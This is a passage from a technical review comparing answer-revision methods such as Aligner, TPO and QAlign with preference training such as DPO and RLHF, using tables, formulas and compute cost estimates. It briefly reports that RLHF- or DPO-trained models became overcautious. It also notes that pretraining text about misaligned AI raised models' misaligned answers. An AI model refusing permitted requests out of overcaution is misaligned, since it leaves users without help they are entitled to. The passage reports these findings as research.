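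The results support this for tone and safety more than for reasoning. They are given as net win rates, meaning the share of comparisons in which judges preferred the corrected answer minus the share in which they preferred the original. When the 7B corrector revised GPT-4's answers, its net win rate was 27.7% on a test of empathy but 6.2% on a test of dialogue summaries, which Ji and colleagues use to measure reasoning. On the same summaries test, its net win rate was 98.8% when it revised answers from Llama2-7B-Chat. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, all three correctors made GPT-4's answers very slightly less reliable. A small corrector can evidently make a strong model's answer kinder or safer, but it can add few facts that the strong model lacks.

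The paper gives two averages for the 7B corrector's gain in helpfulness, 68.9% and 21.9%. Both are correct, but they come from different datasets. The larger is the mean of 82.5% on the empathy test and 55.2% on the summaries. The smaller is the mean of 27.6% on BeaverTails and 16.1% on HarmfulQA, two sets of prompts on harmful topics. The 23.8% gain in harmlessness also comes from those two sets, so 21.9% is the comparable figure for helpfulness. The empathy score may also overstate the gain because Ji and colleagues built a training set of 4,300 prompts from the same collection as the empathy test.

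### Aligner against prompted self-critique

Ji and colleagues also compared the trained 7B corrector with two methods that need no training. One prompted the drafting model to revise its answer using written principles, as in Constitutional AI, and the other prompted it to critique its own answer. The figures are again net win rates over the original answer.

| Drafting model | Measure | Principles | Self-critique | Aligner-7B |
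|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Helpfulness | +20.0% | +26.6% | +17.5% |
| GPT-4 | Harmlessness | +9.7% | +15.3% | +26.9% |
| Alpaca2-7B | Helpfulness | +20.0% | +30.1% | +36.6% |
| Alpaca2-7B | Harmlessness | +24.1% | +14.4% | +58.9% |
| Beaver-7B | Helpfulness | +5.0% | +12.8% | +15.4% |
| Beaver-7B | Harmlessness | +7.7% | −11.6% | +9.0% |
| Llama2-13B-Chat | Helpfulness | −0.5% | +15.0% | +17.8% |
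| Llama2-13B-Chat | Harmlessness | +27.4% | +11.1% | +19.5% |

Aligner wins six of the eight rows. It loses to both prompted methods on GPT-4's helpfulness, and to written principles on Llama2-13B-Chat's harmlessness. The first loss is more informative because GPT-4 was by far the strongest model in the comparison, and its answers were more helpful when it revised them itself than when a 7B corrector did. The weaker models gained more from a corrector trained on better judgements than they could make themselves. These models are now several generations old. If the pattern holds, a small general-purpose corrector would do less to improve a current model's helpfulness, though it may still be useful for enforcing a particular safety standard.

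GPT-4 also wrote some of the corrections in the training data and, together with human annotators, judged the results. A corrector that had picked up GPT-4's style could have been rated higher for it. Chen and colleagues describe a related effect in a study of literary translation. Refinement moved each text towards the refining model's way of writing and mostly improved fluency and style, while accuracy improved less consistently.

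### Correcting one sentence at a time

Aligner reads a finished draft, so if the drafting model goes wrong in the second sentence, everything built on that mistake is already there. Lou, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *Stream Aligner*, have the corrector step in after each sentence. The drafting model writes one sentence, the corrector copies or rewrites it, and the drafting model continues from the corrected version. If $p$ is the text so far, $y^1$ the next sentence and $y^2$ its correction, the loss is the same as Aligner's with the prefix added:

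$$\mathcal{L}(\phi) = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \mu_\phi(y^2 \mid y^1, x, p)\right]$$

This is no longer post-inference alignment, because there is never a complete draft and the corrector writes no instruction, but it does show how much a corrector's ability matters. A 2B corrector improved Llama2-70B-Chat by 41.2% in helpfulness and 36.0% in harmlessness. Aligner-7B, a larger corrector, had improved the same model by no more than about 5% on either measure, although the two papers' tests are not identical.

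In mathematics, an 8B corrector raised the accuracy of Llama3-70B-Instruct by 3.5%, and a 70B corrector raised it by 3.6% after fifteen rounds. The small difference suggests that most of the ability came from the drafting model, which could continue correctly once a bad step was removed.

Lou and colleagues also report that scores rise with the number of corrected sentences. This is partly an artefact, because after a few rounds the answer is only a few sentences long, and judges find such short answers unhelpful. In later rounds, helpfulness falls as the answers become wordy, while harmlessness keeps rising.

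### Whether the specific instruction does the work

The content of the judgement may matter less than the discussion so far assumes, because any second pass might improve the answer. Madaan and colleagues found mixed evidence when they tested generic feedback, which made results much worse in sentiment reversal but hardly any worse in code optimisation.

The best evidence that any second pass improves an answer comes from Ma, Tian and colleagues (2025). In *Improving Preference Alignment of LLM with Inference-Free Self-Refinement*, they found that one fixed sentence, "please generate a better response", improves answers without any feedback on the draft. When GPT-4o-mini received this sentence after its own draft, the new answer beat the draft 95.2% of the time. The figures for Qwen2-7B and Llama3-8B were 87.0% and 77.1%. When the sentence came straight after the question, with no draft,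 the answers still won between 67% and 73% of comparisons with answers generated without it.

The example is a riddle about what runs around a yard without moving. The draft is "A fence." The "better" response gives the same answer and adds a three-sentence explanation. Judges' preference for longer answers could explain some of those wins.

The wording of the instruction has a small effect. Ma and colleagues measured how well an untuned Llama3-8B predicted the answers that people preferred, with a lower loss meaning a better prediction. The loss was 2.283 with the question alone. Asking for a "better" response reduced it to 2.262, asking for "another" reduced it only to 2.275, and asking for a "worse" one left it almost unchanged at 2.284. Adding a rejected answer to the request for a better one reduced the loss much further, to 2.171. So the model gains a little from being told the direction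 of improvement and much more from having an earlier answer to work from, and neither requires a critique.

*Refining Over Resampling* (Bilal, Mohsin and colleagues, 2026) tested how the critique affects accuracy in mathematics. The system writes eight solutions, takes each through four rounds of rewriting, critique and correction, and then chooses an answer by a vote among the eight. A second version leaves out the critique, so the corrector receives only the solution. The table shows accuracy for both versions and for a vote among eight unrevised solutions.

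| Model | Benchmark | Plain vote | Rounds without critique | Rounds with critique |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | AMC | 17.5% | 27.5% | 32.5% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | OlympiadBench | 12.5% | 23.0% | 24.5% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | MATH500 | 29.4% | 55.6% | 58.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | AMC | 60.0% | 65.0% | 67.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | OlympiadBench | 39.5% | 44.9% | 47.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | MATH500 | 79.0% | 80.4% | 81.6% |

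The critique helped in every row, but most of the gain remained without it. On MATH500, the smaller model gained 28.6 points with the critique and 26.2 without it. Bilal and colleagues conclude that the critique provides useful feedback and is not just a way of using more tokens. Their test can't separate the two, because removing the critique also reduces the amount of text generated. The comparison with the plain vote was also unequal, since the vote used 8 generations per problem and the full system used 104.

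Li and colleagues' "revision" baseline, which is TPO without the rejected answer, doesn't settle the question either. The model still writes a specific critique, and the reward model still determines which draft the model revises, so the baseline tests only how much it helps to contrast a good answer with a bad one.

A proper test needs a placebo, an instruction with the right form but no relevant content. İşcan (2026), in *Falsification, Not Exposure*, ran such a test on three code models with 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters, using 290 cases in which eight earlier programs had all failed. Each method had the same number of new attempts. Showing the model its failing program led to 8 solutions. Adding generic bullet points, the placebo, raised this to 11, and replacing them with facts from the failed tests raised it to 26. The content of the feedback therefore mattered here, although the advantage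 over the placebo is not entirely secure, since it reversed in a small separate sample. Starting afresh, with no feedback and no failing program, also solved 26. Seeing their own failed code seems to have harmed these small models, and the facts seem to have offset that harm.

Specific feedback has a better chance of helping larger models. *What Drives Interactive Improvement from Feedback?* (Cupiał, Pobłocki et al., 2026) tested thirteen open models with 1 to 120 billion parameters. Each model had up to ten attempts at each problem, and an automatic checker stopped the run once an answer was correct. Between attempts, the model received no feedback, its own feedback, or feedback from another model acting as a teacher, which did not have the solution. The table gives the average share of problems solved by the tenth attempt.

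| Task | Retry only | Own feedback | Best outside teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olympiad mathematics | 43.9% | 48.6% | 60.5% |
| Competitive programming | 52.8% | 57.0% | 68.7% |
| Linguistic puzzles | 12.0% | 12.6% | 21.6% |
| Visual grid puzzles | 18.2% | 26.9% | 33.2% |

Retrying alone produced roughly half the improvement seen with the best teacher. A model's own feedback added several points on three tasks and almost nothing on the linguistic puzzles, whereas the best teacher added between 10 and 17 points over retrying. The best-teacher figures in the last column are somewhat optimistic, because Cupiał and colleagues chose the strongest teacher for each model. The gap is still wide, though, and it fits the other results. Much of the improvement from a second pass comes from trying again, and a specific instruction is worth adding when it supplies something the drafting model could not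 have produced itself.

The drafting model also has to be able to use the feedback. In these experiments, the gains varied much more with the model receiving the feedback than with the one giving it. GPT-OSS-120B solved more problems than Gemma4-31B at the first attempt on three of the four tasks, but Gemma usually gained far more from feedback and finished ahead. A developer may therefore improve a revision loop more by changing the model that revises than by finding a better critic.

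## Whether revision can match training on the same preferences

Suppose a developer has one set of preferences, in the form of a reward model or the comparisons behind it. The developer can train the model on them, or leave the model alone and use them to revise each answer. There is a short argument that revision should do about as well:

1. Preference optimisation mostly moves probability among answers that the model could already give.
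2. A well-chosen context can move probability among those answers in the same way.
3. Therefore revision can match preference optimisation.

Li and colleagues describe TPO in similar terms. The claim about preference optimisation is fairly well supported. Whether the claim about contexts holds depends on the model, and the conclusion doesn't apply to every kind of training.

### The distribution that preference training aims for

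The policy that minimises the RLHF loss exactly, which is also the starting point for deriving DPO, is

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

The formula multiplies each answer's old probability by $\exp(r/\beta)$, then divides by $Z(x)$, the sum of these products, so that the new probabilities add up to 1. Faria and Smith (2025), in *Sample, Don't Search*, treat the formula as an application of Bayes' rule, with the starting model as the prior and the exponential of the reward as the evidence that people would like the answer.

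Take a model with three possible answers to some question, and let $\beta$ be 0.5.

| Answer | Old probability | Reward | $\exp(r/\beta)$ | Product | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.13 |
| B | 0.25 | 1 | 7.39 | 1.85 | 0.35 |
| C | 0.05 | 2 | 54.60 | 2.73 | 0.52 |

The products add up to 5.28, which is $Z$. The best answer's probability rises from 5% to about 50%, and the average reward rises from 0.35 to 1.38. The worst answer still has a probability of 13% because of the penalty for drift. The best answer would have a probability of more than 99.9% with $\beta$ at 0.1, but only 11% with $\beta$ at 2.

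An answer that starts with zero probability stays at zero, whatever its reward. Language models give almost every string some probability, so in practice this limit matters for answers that are very rare. If the model gave a fourth answer once in a billion draws, and it also had a reward of 2, the optimum in this example would make it about ten times as likely, which is still only once in 100 million draws.

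The formula describes the policy that training aims for, which a trained network may not reach. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) explains that the formula assumes a free choice among all possible policies. A real network uses the same weights for every prompt. Faria and Smith argue that training must therefore sacrifice accuracy on individual prompts to do well on average, which is an argument for working on one prompt at a time.

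### Reaching the same distribution without training

Faria and Smith's own method, QAlign, draws answers from $\pi^*$ without touching the weights. It works as follows:

1. The model writes a draft $y$.
2. The software picks a random point in the draft, keeps the text before it and has the model write a new ending. This gives a new version $y'$.
3. The reward model scores $y'$, and the software accepts it with probability

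$$\min\left\{1,\; \exp\left(\frac{r(x,y') - r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)\frac{|y|}{|y'|}\right\}$$

where $|y|$ is the length of the text. If the software rejects $y'$, it keeps $y$.

Steps 2 and 3 repeat many times. When the two versions are equally long, the software always accepts a higher-scoring version, and at $\beta = 0.5$ it accepts one that scores a point lower about 14% of the time. Because it sometimes accepts lower-scoring versions, the chain visits answers in proportion to $\pi^*$ instead of moving only toward the answer the reward model scores highest. QAlign then returns the most common final answer or, for open-ended requests, the text most similar to the others.

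Faria and Smith applied QAlign to a version of Tülu 3 8B, an open model, that had only supervised fine-tuning. They compared it with the version trained with DPO. QAlign's reward model was trained on the same preference data as the DPO version. Each method had 1,024 samples per question, and the models without QAlign answered by a vote among their samples. The figures are percentages.

| Method | MATH500 | GSM8K | TruthfulQA | MMLU-Redux | IFEval | Average |
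|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT model, vote | 49.4 | 86.3 | 43.7 | 59.4 | 72.6 | 62.3 |
| SFT model, QAlign | 58.0 | 87.8 | 51.5 | 62.5 | 75.4 | 67.1 |
| DPO model, vote | 55.8 | 87.9 | 45.4 | 62.7 | 76.2 | 65.6 |

The DPO model scores higher on three of the five tests, but by less than a point on each. QAlign's higher average comes from TruthfulQA and the harder of the two mathematics sets. On this evidence, most of the improvement from DPO could also have been achieved without changing the model's weights.

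Choosing the single highest-scoring answer worked much worse. Best-of-$N$ on the SFT model, with the same reward model and 1,024 samples, averaged 53.5%, below even the plain vote. Faria and Smith show that, under strong assumptions, best-of-$N$ also approximates the reweighted distribution, but with a $\beta$ that shrinks as $N$ grows. With enough samples, the penalty for drift almost disappears, and the search finds answers that score highly because of the reward model's mistakes. TPO also returns its highest-scoring answer, with no penalty for drift. By default it chooses among only 15 answers, so the risk is smaller, but it grows with the number of answers.

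QAlign is not post-inference alignment, because no model writes an instruction. Faria and Smith considered having the model refine its own draft in step 2, but they cite evidence that models often can't find their own errors. They would also have given up the simple acceptance rule if they had used a different model for the rewrites.

### Knowledge the model does not have

One objection is that training can teach a model things it did not know. Continued pre-training raises the probability of whatever its documents contain, with no reward in its loss and no penalty for moving away from the starting model. If a hospital changed its dosing rules last month, an older model gives the new figure almost no probability, and its critique of its own answer won't contain the figure either. Training on the hospital's documents can put the figure into the weights, while a revision loop can use it only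 if someone supplies those documents to the critic.

Continued pre-training can change how a model behaves as well as what it knows. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) gave models an additional billion tokens at the end of their training, including text about aligned or misaligned AI. Text about aligned AI lowered the base models' rate of misaligned answers, and text about misaligned AI raised it. Adding this text late had a larger effect than spreading it throughout pre-training.

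The objection does not refute the premise about preference optimisation, but it narrows the conclusion. Revision may match training on preferences without matching training on new documents. Selecting among a model's own answers is more limited still. Hosseini, Mandal and Zhang (2026) acknowledge in *Inference-Time Nash Alignment* that their selection methods cannot recover good answers when the starting model gives them negligible probability, and that fine-tuning remains necessary in such cases.

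An instruction has an advantage over selection when the model rarely gives the desired answer. A model that seldom mentions a drug's side effects will probably mention them nearly every time if instructed to, whereas best-of-$N$ can select such an answer only if at least one of the $N$ samples mentions them. But this assumes that the model knows the side effects and that a context can substitute for training.

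### Whether a context can do the work of training

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2024) give the most direct theoretical support in *A Theoretical Understanding of Self-Correction through In-context Alignment*. They prove that a transformer, the type of network behind current language models, can carry out a step of preference training inside its context. In their simplified setting, a question is a vector $x$ and the right answer is an unknown linear function of it. The context contains several answers, possibly all wrong, each with a reward, and the network has to use these to improve its own guess.

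With two answers, $y_1$ preferred to $y_2$, one step of gradient descent on the usual preference loss moves the guess $\hat{y}$ by

$$\Delta \hat{y} = 2\eta\, p_2\,(y_1 - y_2)$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $p_2$ is the probability, judging by the current guess, that $y_2$ would have won. So the guess moves in the direction that leads from the rejected answer to the preferred one, and it moves further when the preference comes as more of a surprise. Wang and colleagues show that one attention layer with two heads can compute this. One head picks out the answer with the higher reward, and the other takes a weighted average of both answers. Ranking $N$ answers takes $N-1$ stacked blocks.

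This is close to the task a language model is given in TPO, where it sees a chosen and a rejected answer. However, the theorem shows only that suitable weights exist, and ordinary training may not produce them. The feedback is a number for each answer, with no written critique. Wang and colleagues also find that inaccurate rewards act like wrong labels in training.

Work on prompt tuning gives reasons to doubt that revision can match training. In prompt tuning, developers leave the model's weights alone and train a string of vectors to put in front of the input. The vectors need not correspond to words, so they can do at least as much as a written instruction. But *Universality and Limitations of Prompt Tuning* (2023) proves that for a simple transformer there are datasets of just two examples that no such prompt can fit, however long, but that adjusting the weights can. The proof requires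 one prompt to serve both examples, whereas a revision loop writes a new instruction for each draft, so the result does not rule out revision matching training.

An analysis by Petrov and colleagues, cited in *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (2025), found that prompts can bring out skills a model already has but may fail to teach tasks that need new attention patterns, meaning changes in which parts of the text the network draws on at each point. The reason is in dispute, because *PrefixMemory-Tuning* (2025) reports that trained prefixes change attention patterns considerably, especially when they are long compared with the input, and still perform badly.

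These limits may not matter much for preference optimisation, because a fine-tuned model can usually already write polite, thorough or cautious answers and only needs to write them more often. This idea is close to the superficial alignment hypothesis.

In *Towards a theory of inference-time alignment with unknown rewards*, Hanneke, Wang and Xu (2026) study what preferences a system can learn to satisfy without changing the answering model. In their setup, every answer is either good or bad, and on almost every prompt the model gives a good answer with probability at least $\gamma$. The learner sees $m$ training prompts, each with $k$ of the model's answers marked good or bad. On a new prompt, it sees $k$ fresh answers and must pick a good one.

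Hanneke and colleagues prove that a system can learn to pick good answers as reliably as one likes if and only if a number they call the alignment dimension is finite. To define it, take $d$ pairs of answers, and suppose that for every way of labeling one answer in each pair good and the other bad, some standard in the class of possible standards agrees with the labels. The alignment dimension is the largest $d$ for which such a set of pairs exists. If it is infinite, people's verdicts on any number of pairs may be no help in predicting their verdict on the next one.

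Hanneke and colleagues' method learns to compare two answers at a time, holds a tournament among the $k$ candidates and returns the one with the most wins. If there are $B$ bad candidates and every comparison between a good and a bad candidate is correct, each good candidate wins at least $B$ times and each bad one at most $B-1$ times, so the winner is good. Learning a good-or-bad score and then maximising it can fail where the tournament succeeds. They leave open whether a graded score, like the one TPO uses, would avoid this failure.

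The candidates must also include a good answer in the first place. For this to happen with probability at least $1-\epsilon$, it is enough to draw

$$k \geq \frac{1}{\gamma}\log\frac{1}{\epsilon}$$

answers. If one answer in twenty is good, 93 draws give a 99% chance of at least one. If one in a thousand is good, the formula asks for 4,606. This supports the conclusion of the argument without supporting the premise about contexts. A fixed model can satisfy learnable preferences reliably, but in the theory it does so by selection, and nothing in the theorem covers rewriting. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026), which also analyses sampling followed by selection, likewise leaves methods that adapt their sampling as they go to future work.

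An instruction could raise $\gamma$. If it made good answers seven times as common, 35% instead of 5%, then 14 draws would achieve as much as 93 do at 5%. Experiments are needed to measure how far real instructions raise $\gamma$.

### TPO against DPO on one model

Li and colleagues ran the experiment that comes closest to testing the whole argument. They started from a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model with only supervised fine-tuning. To train the DPO version, they had this model write five answers to each prompt in UltraFeedback, a preference dataset, and used a reward model to pick the best and worst as a training pair. For TPO, at its default setting, they used the same reward model and left the starting model unchanged.

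| Benchmark | Untreated | DPO | TPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2, raw win rate | 16.8 | 23.1 | 40.5 |
| AlpacaEval 2, corrected for length | 27.8 | 32.3 | 33.0 |
| Arena-Hard | 44.1 | 50.4 | 69.7 |
| HH-RLHF, reward score | −4.1 | −2.8 | −0.6 |
| XSTest | 87.8 | 89.8 | 90.4 |
| MATH-500 | 61.8 | 63.4 | 71.2 |

XSTest measures whether a model refuses unsafe requests and answers safe ones that only look unsafe. TPO did better than DPO on every line, and also on BeaverTails. Taken at face value, the table shows that revision does better than training on the same preferences.

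TPO leads DPO by 17 points on AlpacaEval's raw measure, but by less than one point after correction for length. Both figures come from the same answers, so much of the raw lead is probably due to longer answers. Arena-Hard also relies on an automatic judge, and Li and colleagues give no length-corrected score for it, so the 19-point lead there may have the same cause.

The HH-RLHF and BeaverTails results have a different problem, which is that both are average scores from the reward model that guided TPO. DPO was also trained on that model's scores, but TPO uses the model to score the test answers themselves and keeps the highest-scoring one. This is less worrying because when Li and colleagues guided TPO with a different reward model, the answers scored 0.1 on HH-RLHF, higher than the −0.6 from the run guided by the scoring model. The gain evidently doesn't depend only on one reward model's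 quirks, although both reward models may give longer answers higher scores.

MATH-500 is the best evidence because its answers are right or wrong. With 500 problems, DPO's gain of 1.6 points over the untreated model could easily be chance, but TPO's lead of 7.8 points over DPO probably isn't. But the DPO model answered each problem once, while TPO chose from 15 answers and used far more compute per question. The table has no best-of-15 results for either the DPO model or the untreated model, so it doesn't show how much of TPO's lead comes from the instructions and how much from selection. Faria and Smith's comparison is fairer in this respect because both sides had the same number of samples, but it doesn't test instructions.

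Li and colleagues also applied TPO to Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, Meta's own version of the model, which had full preference training. Its Arena-Hard score rose from 59.0 to 69.5 and its MATH-500 score from 66.4 to 71.6, almost exactly the scores that the model without preference training reached under TPO. But the Instruct model did better under TPO on HH-RLHF and on AlpacaEval 2, where its raw win rate was 48.5, against 40.5 for the model without preference training. Revision seems to replace some of the effects of preference training and add to others.

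### A second run of the comparison, and the 8B failure

Mo and colleagues repeated the comparison while testing TSAN, their method for merging answers. They used the same 70B starting model, compressed to four bits per weight. They trained their own DPO version and ran TPO for five rounds.

| Benchmark | Untreated | DPO | TPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2, raw win rate | 4.9 | 15.8 | 22.2 |
| AlpacaEval 2, corrected for length | 3.0 | 9.5 | 18.3 |
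| Arena-Hard 2 | 5.5 | 6.3 | 6.0 |
| HH-RLHF, reward score | −6.65 | −2.94 | −2.96 |
| XSTest | 75.2 | 64.1 | 76.6 |
| MATH-500 | 22.0 | 25.8 | 32.0 |

TPO again leads in mathematics, and this time it still leads on AlpacaEval 2 after the correction for length. TPO and DPO are level on HH-RLHF and on Arena-Hard 2, a newer version of the test. These figures call for some caution because the untreated model solves 22% of MATH-500 here and 62% in Li and colleagues' paper, and it is unclear how much of that drop comes from compression and how much from differences in testing. Still, in both experiments TPO is at least roughly level with DPO on this model.

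Revision can fail with smaller models, as when Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's scores fell under TPO. Yet DPO and QAlign both improved Tülu 3, another Llama model of that size. The models and tests differ, so the contrast is only suggestive, but it points to the written instructions as the problem. An 8B model can evidently give better answers than it usually does, and a reward model can identify them. The premise about contexts therefore seems to hold only for models that follow instructions well enough. Li and colleagues suggest training small models for the revision steps, which would lose part of the advantage of not changing the weights.

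The gains are smaller when the model is already strong. In Mo and colleagues' tests, TPO raised gpt-oss 20B's score on Arena-Hard 2 by only 2.7 points, while its MATH-500 score fell from 96.0% to 95.0%.

### Aligner against SFT, RLHF and DPO

An older comparison used a trained corrector, Aligner, instead of written instructions. In 2024 Ji and colleagues fine-tuned Alpaca-7B separately with SFT, RLHF and DPO on each of several datasets. They compared each resulting model with the original Alpaca-7B plus an Aligner trained on the same dataset. The figures are Aligner's net win rates over each fine-tuned model.

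| Training data | Opponent | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aligner's own corrections | SFT | +23.1% | +0.4% |
| Aligner's own corrections | RLHF | +24.4% | +21.9% |
| Aligner's own corrections | DPO | +49.1% | +0.1% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | RLHF | +8.7% | +8.8% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | DPO | +33.3% | +27.0% |
| HH-RLHF | RLHF | +9.6% | +3.4% |
| HH-RLHF | DPO | +5.6% | +30.9% |
| UltraFeedback | RLHF | +25.5% | +13.1% |
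| UltraFeedback | DPO | +27.2% | +6.1% |

Aligner never does worse than the trained models, although on its own data it ties with SFT and DPO on harmlessness. Ji and colleagues report that the models trained with RLHF or DPO tended either to become overcautious or to add helpful detail without detecting a danger.

Aligner is itself fine-tuned, which makes this an awkward test of revision against training. It compares training the model that answers with training a second model to correct it. The second model also makes the system larger, so a single larger fine-tuned model might have been a fairer comparison. And Alpaca-7B was a weak model even in 2024, so its answers had many faults to correct.

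### Comparisons from 2026

Newer work has not yet produced a cleaner test. Hosseini and colleagues compared selection with DPO in September 2026. Their method draws 64 answers, has a preference model compare every pair, and finds the mix of answers that no other mix would beat on average. An automatic judge compared the results with reference answers in both orders, to cancel any bias towards the answer shown first. On TLDR, a summarisation dataset, the method raised Llama 3 8B's win rate from 62.9% to 73.5%, close to that of a version trained with DPO.

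However, that DPO model was trained on HelpSteer2 and UltraFeedback, not on TLDR. Hosseini and colleagues also tested selection on those two datasets but left DPO out because it would have had an unfair advantage. The TLDR result comes from 100 prompts, so its standard error is four to five points. Like QAlign, the selection method generates no instructions.

*Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (2026) comes closer to revision. Its baselines include GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that changes the model's weights, and Feedback Descent, which leaves the weights alone and improves a text using comparisons and written feedback. But GRPO receives only rewards, so any difference between their results could come from the written feedback rather than from whether the method changes the weights or a text.

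There appears to be no matched comparison between revision and continued pre-training. *Alignment Pretraining* varies the documents and the stage of training, but does not test a revision loop. A matched test would train one copy of a model on a set of documents and give the same documents to a critic that revises the answers of a second copy, which has not been trained on them. The test would need questions about conduct and questions about facts found only in the documents, because the argument for revision gives reason to expect good results on conduct but not on facts.

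## What each approach costs

Training a model on preferences has a high one-time cost but doesn't make later answers more expensive. Revision costs little to set up, but each answer then requires paying for a critique and a rewrite. Which approach is cheaper depends mostly on how many answers the model will give before its developer wants to change its behavior. Both approaches also have costs other than computing.

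| Kind of cost | Training | Revision |
|---|---|---|
| Computing, paid once | A training run | None, or a smaller run for a reward model or corrector |
| Computing, paid per answer | Nothing extra | Every critique and rewrite |
| Waiting time | Nothing extra | The user waits for the loop to finish |
| Data and labelling | Documents, example answers or comparisons | Anything from a page of rules to a full preference dataset |
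| Storage | A new set of weights for each policy | Some text, plus any reward model or corrector |
| Changing the policy | New data and a new run | A new prompt, or a new judge |

### Break-even volume

The break-even volume is the number of answers after which training once costs less than revising every answer:

$$V^* = \frac{C_{\text{train}}}{c_{\text{revise}}}$$

Here $C_{\text{train}}$ is the cost of the training run and $c_{\text{revise}}$ is the extra cost of revising one answer.

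Li and colleagues estimate the compute each approach needs for a 70-billion-parameter model. Training it with DPO on 64,000 examples takes about 72,840 PFLOPs, where one PFLOP is $10^{15}$ arithmetic operations. Answering one query with TPO takes about 9.3 PFLOPs, so TPO breaks even with DPO training at about 7,800 queries.

The paper reports that a TPO query takes "less than 0.01%" of the computation used in the DPO run. The ratio is 0.013%, as Li and colleagues' conference poster states. The error is minor, but the comparison is misleading because the training run improves every answer the model later gives, while TPO's 9.3 PFLOPs improve only one.

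Two rules of thumb help check these estimates. Running a model takes about 2 × parameters × tokens operations, counting both the tokens it reads and those it writes. Bilal and colleagues use this formula. Training takes about 6 × parameters × tokens, because calculating how to adjust the weights takes roughly twice as many operations as running the model forward. DPO also runs a frozen reference model, which brings the multiplier to 8. For 70 billion parameters and 64,000 examples of 2,048 tokens, that gives about 73,400 PFLOPs, within 1% of the published figure.

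However, this calculation counts one text per example, while DPO processes two answers. It also leaves out the five answers per prompt that the model wrote to produce the training pairs. At 500 tokens each, those would add some 22,000 PFLOPs and raise the break-even volume to about 10,000. Failed runs and tests of different settings would raise it further. So would correcting the 9.3 PFLOPs for revision, which assume a maximum context of 4,096 tokens, although many real exchanges are shorter, and include the draft that the user would have received anyway. The true break-even volume could easily be two or three times the calculated one, which matters to a small firm but not to a large service.

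### Busy services and changing policies

A service that revised a million answers a day with TPO would use 9.3 million PFLOPs daily, enough for 128 DPO training runs. It would use as much compute as one DPO run every 7,800 queries, or about every eleven minutes.

If the developer keeps rewriting the policy, each new version needs its own training run, so the break-even volume applies to each version separately. The table shows how many queries a day the service needs before training is cheaper.

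| How long each policy lasts | Break-even queries per day |
|---|---|
| One day | 7,800 |
| One week | 1,120 |
| 30 days | 260 |
| One year | 21 |

A company whose internal assistant answers 200 questions a day under rules that change weekly would use less computing by revising answers than by retraining the model. If the rules changed weekly at the service with a million queries a day, revising a week's answers would still take about 890 times as much computing as retraining. The rules would have to change every eleven minutes for TPO to use as little computing as retraining.

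Continued pre-training moves the threshold, but not by enough to help a busy service. By the rule above, training a 70B model on one billion tokens takes

$$6 \times (70 \times 10^9) \times 10^9 = 4.2 \times 10^{20}$$

operations, or 420,000 PFLOPs. That is the price of about 45,000 TPO queries, or 65 minutes of traffic at a million queries a day. If the purpose of the training is to teach the model new facts, a revision loop would also have to read the relevant documents each time. Reading 5,000 tokens costs a 70B model 0.7 PFLOPs, so 600,000 such readings would cost as much as the training run.

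All these figures compare costs as if both methods gave equally good answers. In Li and colleagues' tests, TPO scored higher than DPO, so some developers may reasonably pay more for it.

### Cheaper and dearer loops

TPO uses a lot of compute for a revision method, since it generates 19 texts for one reply. A simpler loop on the same 70B model could draft an answer, critique it and rewrite it once. With a question of 100 tokens, a draft of 500, a critique of 200 and a rewrite of 500, the critique step processes 800 tokens (the question, draft and critique). The rewrite step processes 1,300, because the model reads those three texts and then writes the new answer. The extra compute is 0.29 PFLOPs, about a thirtieth of TPO's.

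Some drafts need no rewrite. *Self-Refine* can stop as soon as the critic is satisfied, and *ATLAS* (2026) reports that in practice the critic accepts the first draft on most questions. If it accepted 80% of them, the average extra cost in this example would fall by half. (Whether the critic is right to accept them is a different matter.)

A small corrector uses even less compute. A 7B model that reads the question and draft and writes a 500-token correction uses 0.015 PFLOPs, which adds 18% to the compute for the 70B model's draft. The table compares each method with the same DPO run. For the corrector, the comparison first deducts about 2,300 PFLOPs for one training pass over 50,000 examples of this length.

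| Method | Extra PFLOPs per answer | Break-even volume | Time to reach it at a million queries a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| TPO | 9.3 | 7,800 | 11 minutes |
| One critique and one rewrite | 0.29 | 250,000 | 6 hours |
| The same, with 80% of drafts accepted | 0.15 | 490,000 | 12 hours |
| A 7B corrector | 0.015 | 4.6 million | 4.6 days |

The choice of loop changes the answer by a factor of several hundred, but a service of this size passes all of these thresholds within a week.

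Real systems vary just as widely. *CounterRefine* (2026), which checks factual answers against newly retrieved evidence, adds one model call and two or three searches per question. *Can Test-Time Reconstruction Close the Loop on Latent Reasoning?* (2026) reports that three rounds of Self-Refine used an average of 64,381 tokens per question on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, because long reasoning makes every step of the loop long. On a 70B model, that would take about 9 PFLOPs, as much as a TPO reply. Self-Refine's accuracy was 53%, while the paper's own method, which does its refining in the model's internal representations instead of in text, reached 63% with 10,280 tokens.

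Extra rounds of revision soon stop improving answers enough to justify the added computation. In *Confidence-Calibrated Inference Expansion for Evaluator-Guided Test-Time Reasoning*, Liang and Kawaguchi (2026) gave models reasoning problems with checkable answers and up to four rounds of critique and revision. They also trained a small controller that decides after each round whether to return the latest draft, go back to an earlier answer or run another round.

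| Policy | Problems solved | Computing, relative to the first draft |
|---|---|---|
| First draft only | 60.3% | 1.0 |
| Best fixed number of rounds | 68.1% | 2.6 |
| All four rounds | 68.8% | 4.2 |
| Controller | 68.4% | 2.2 |

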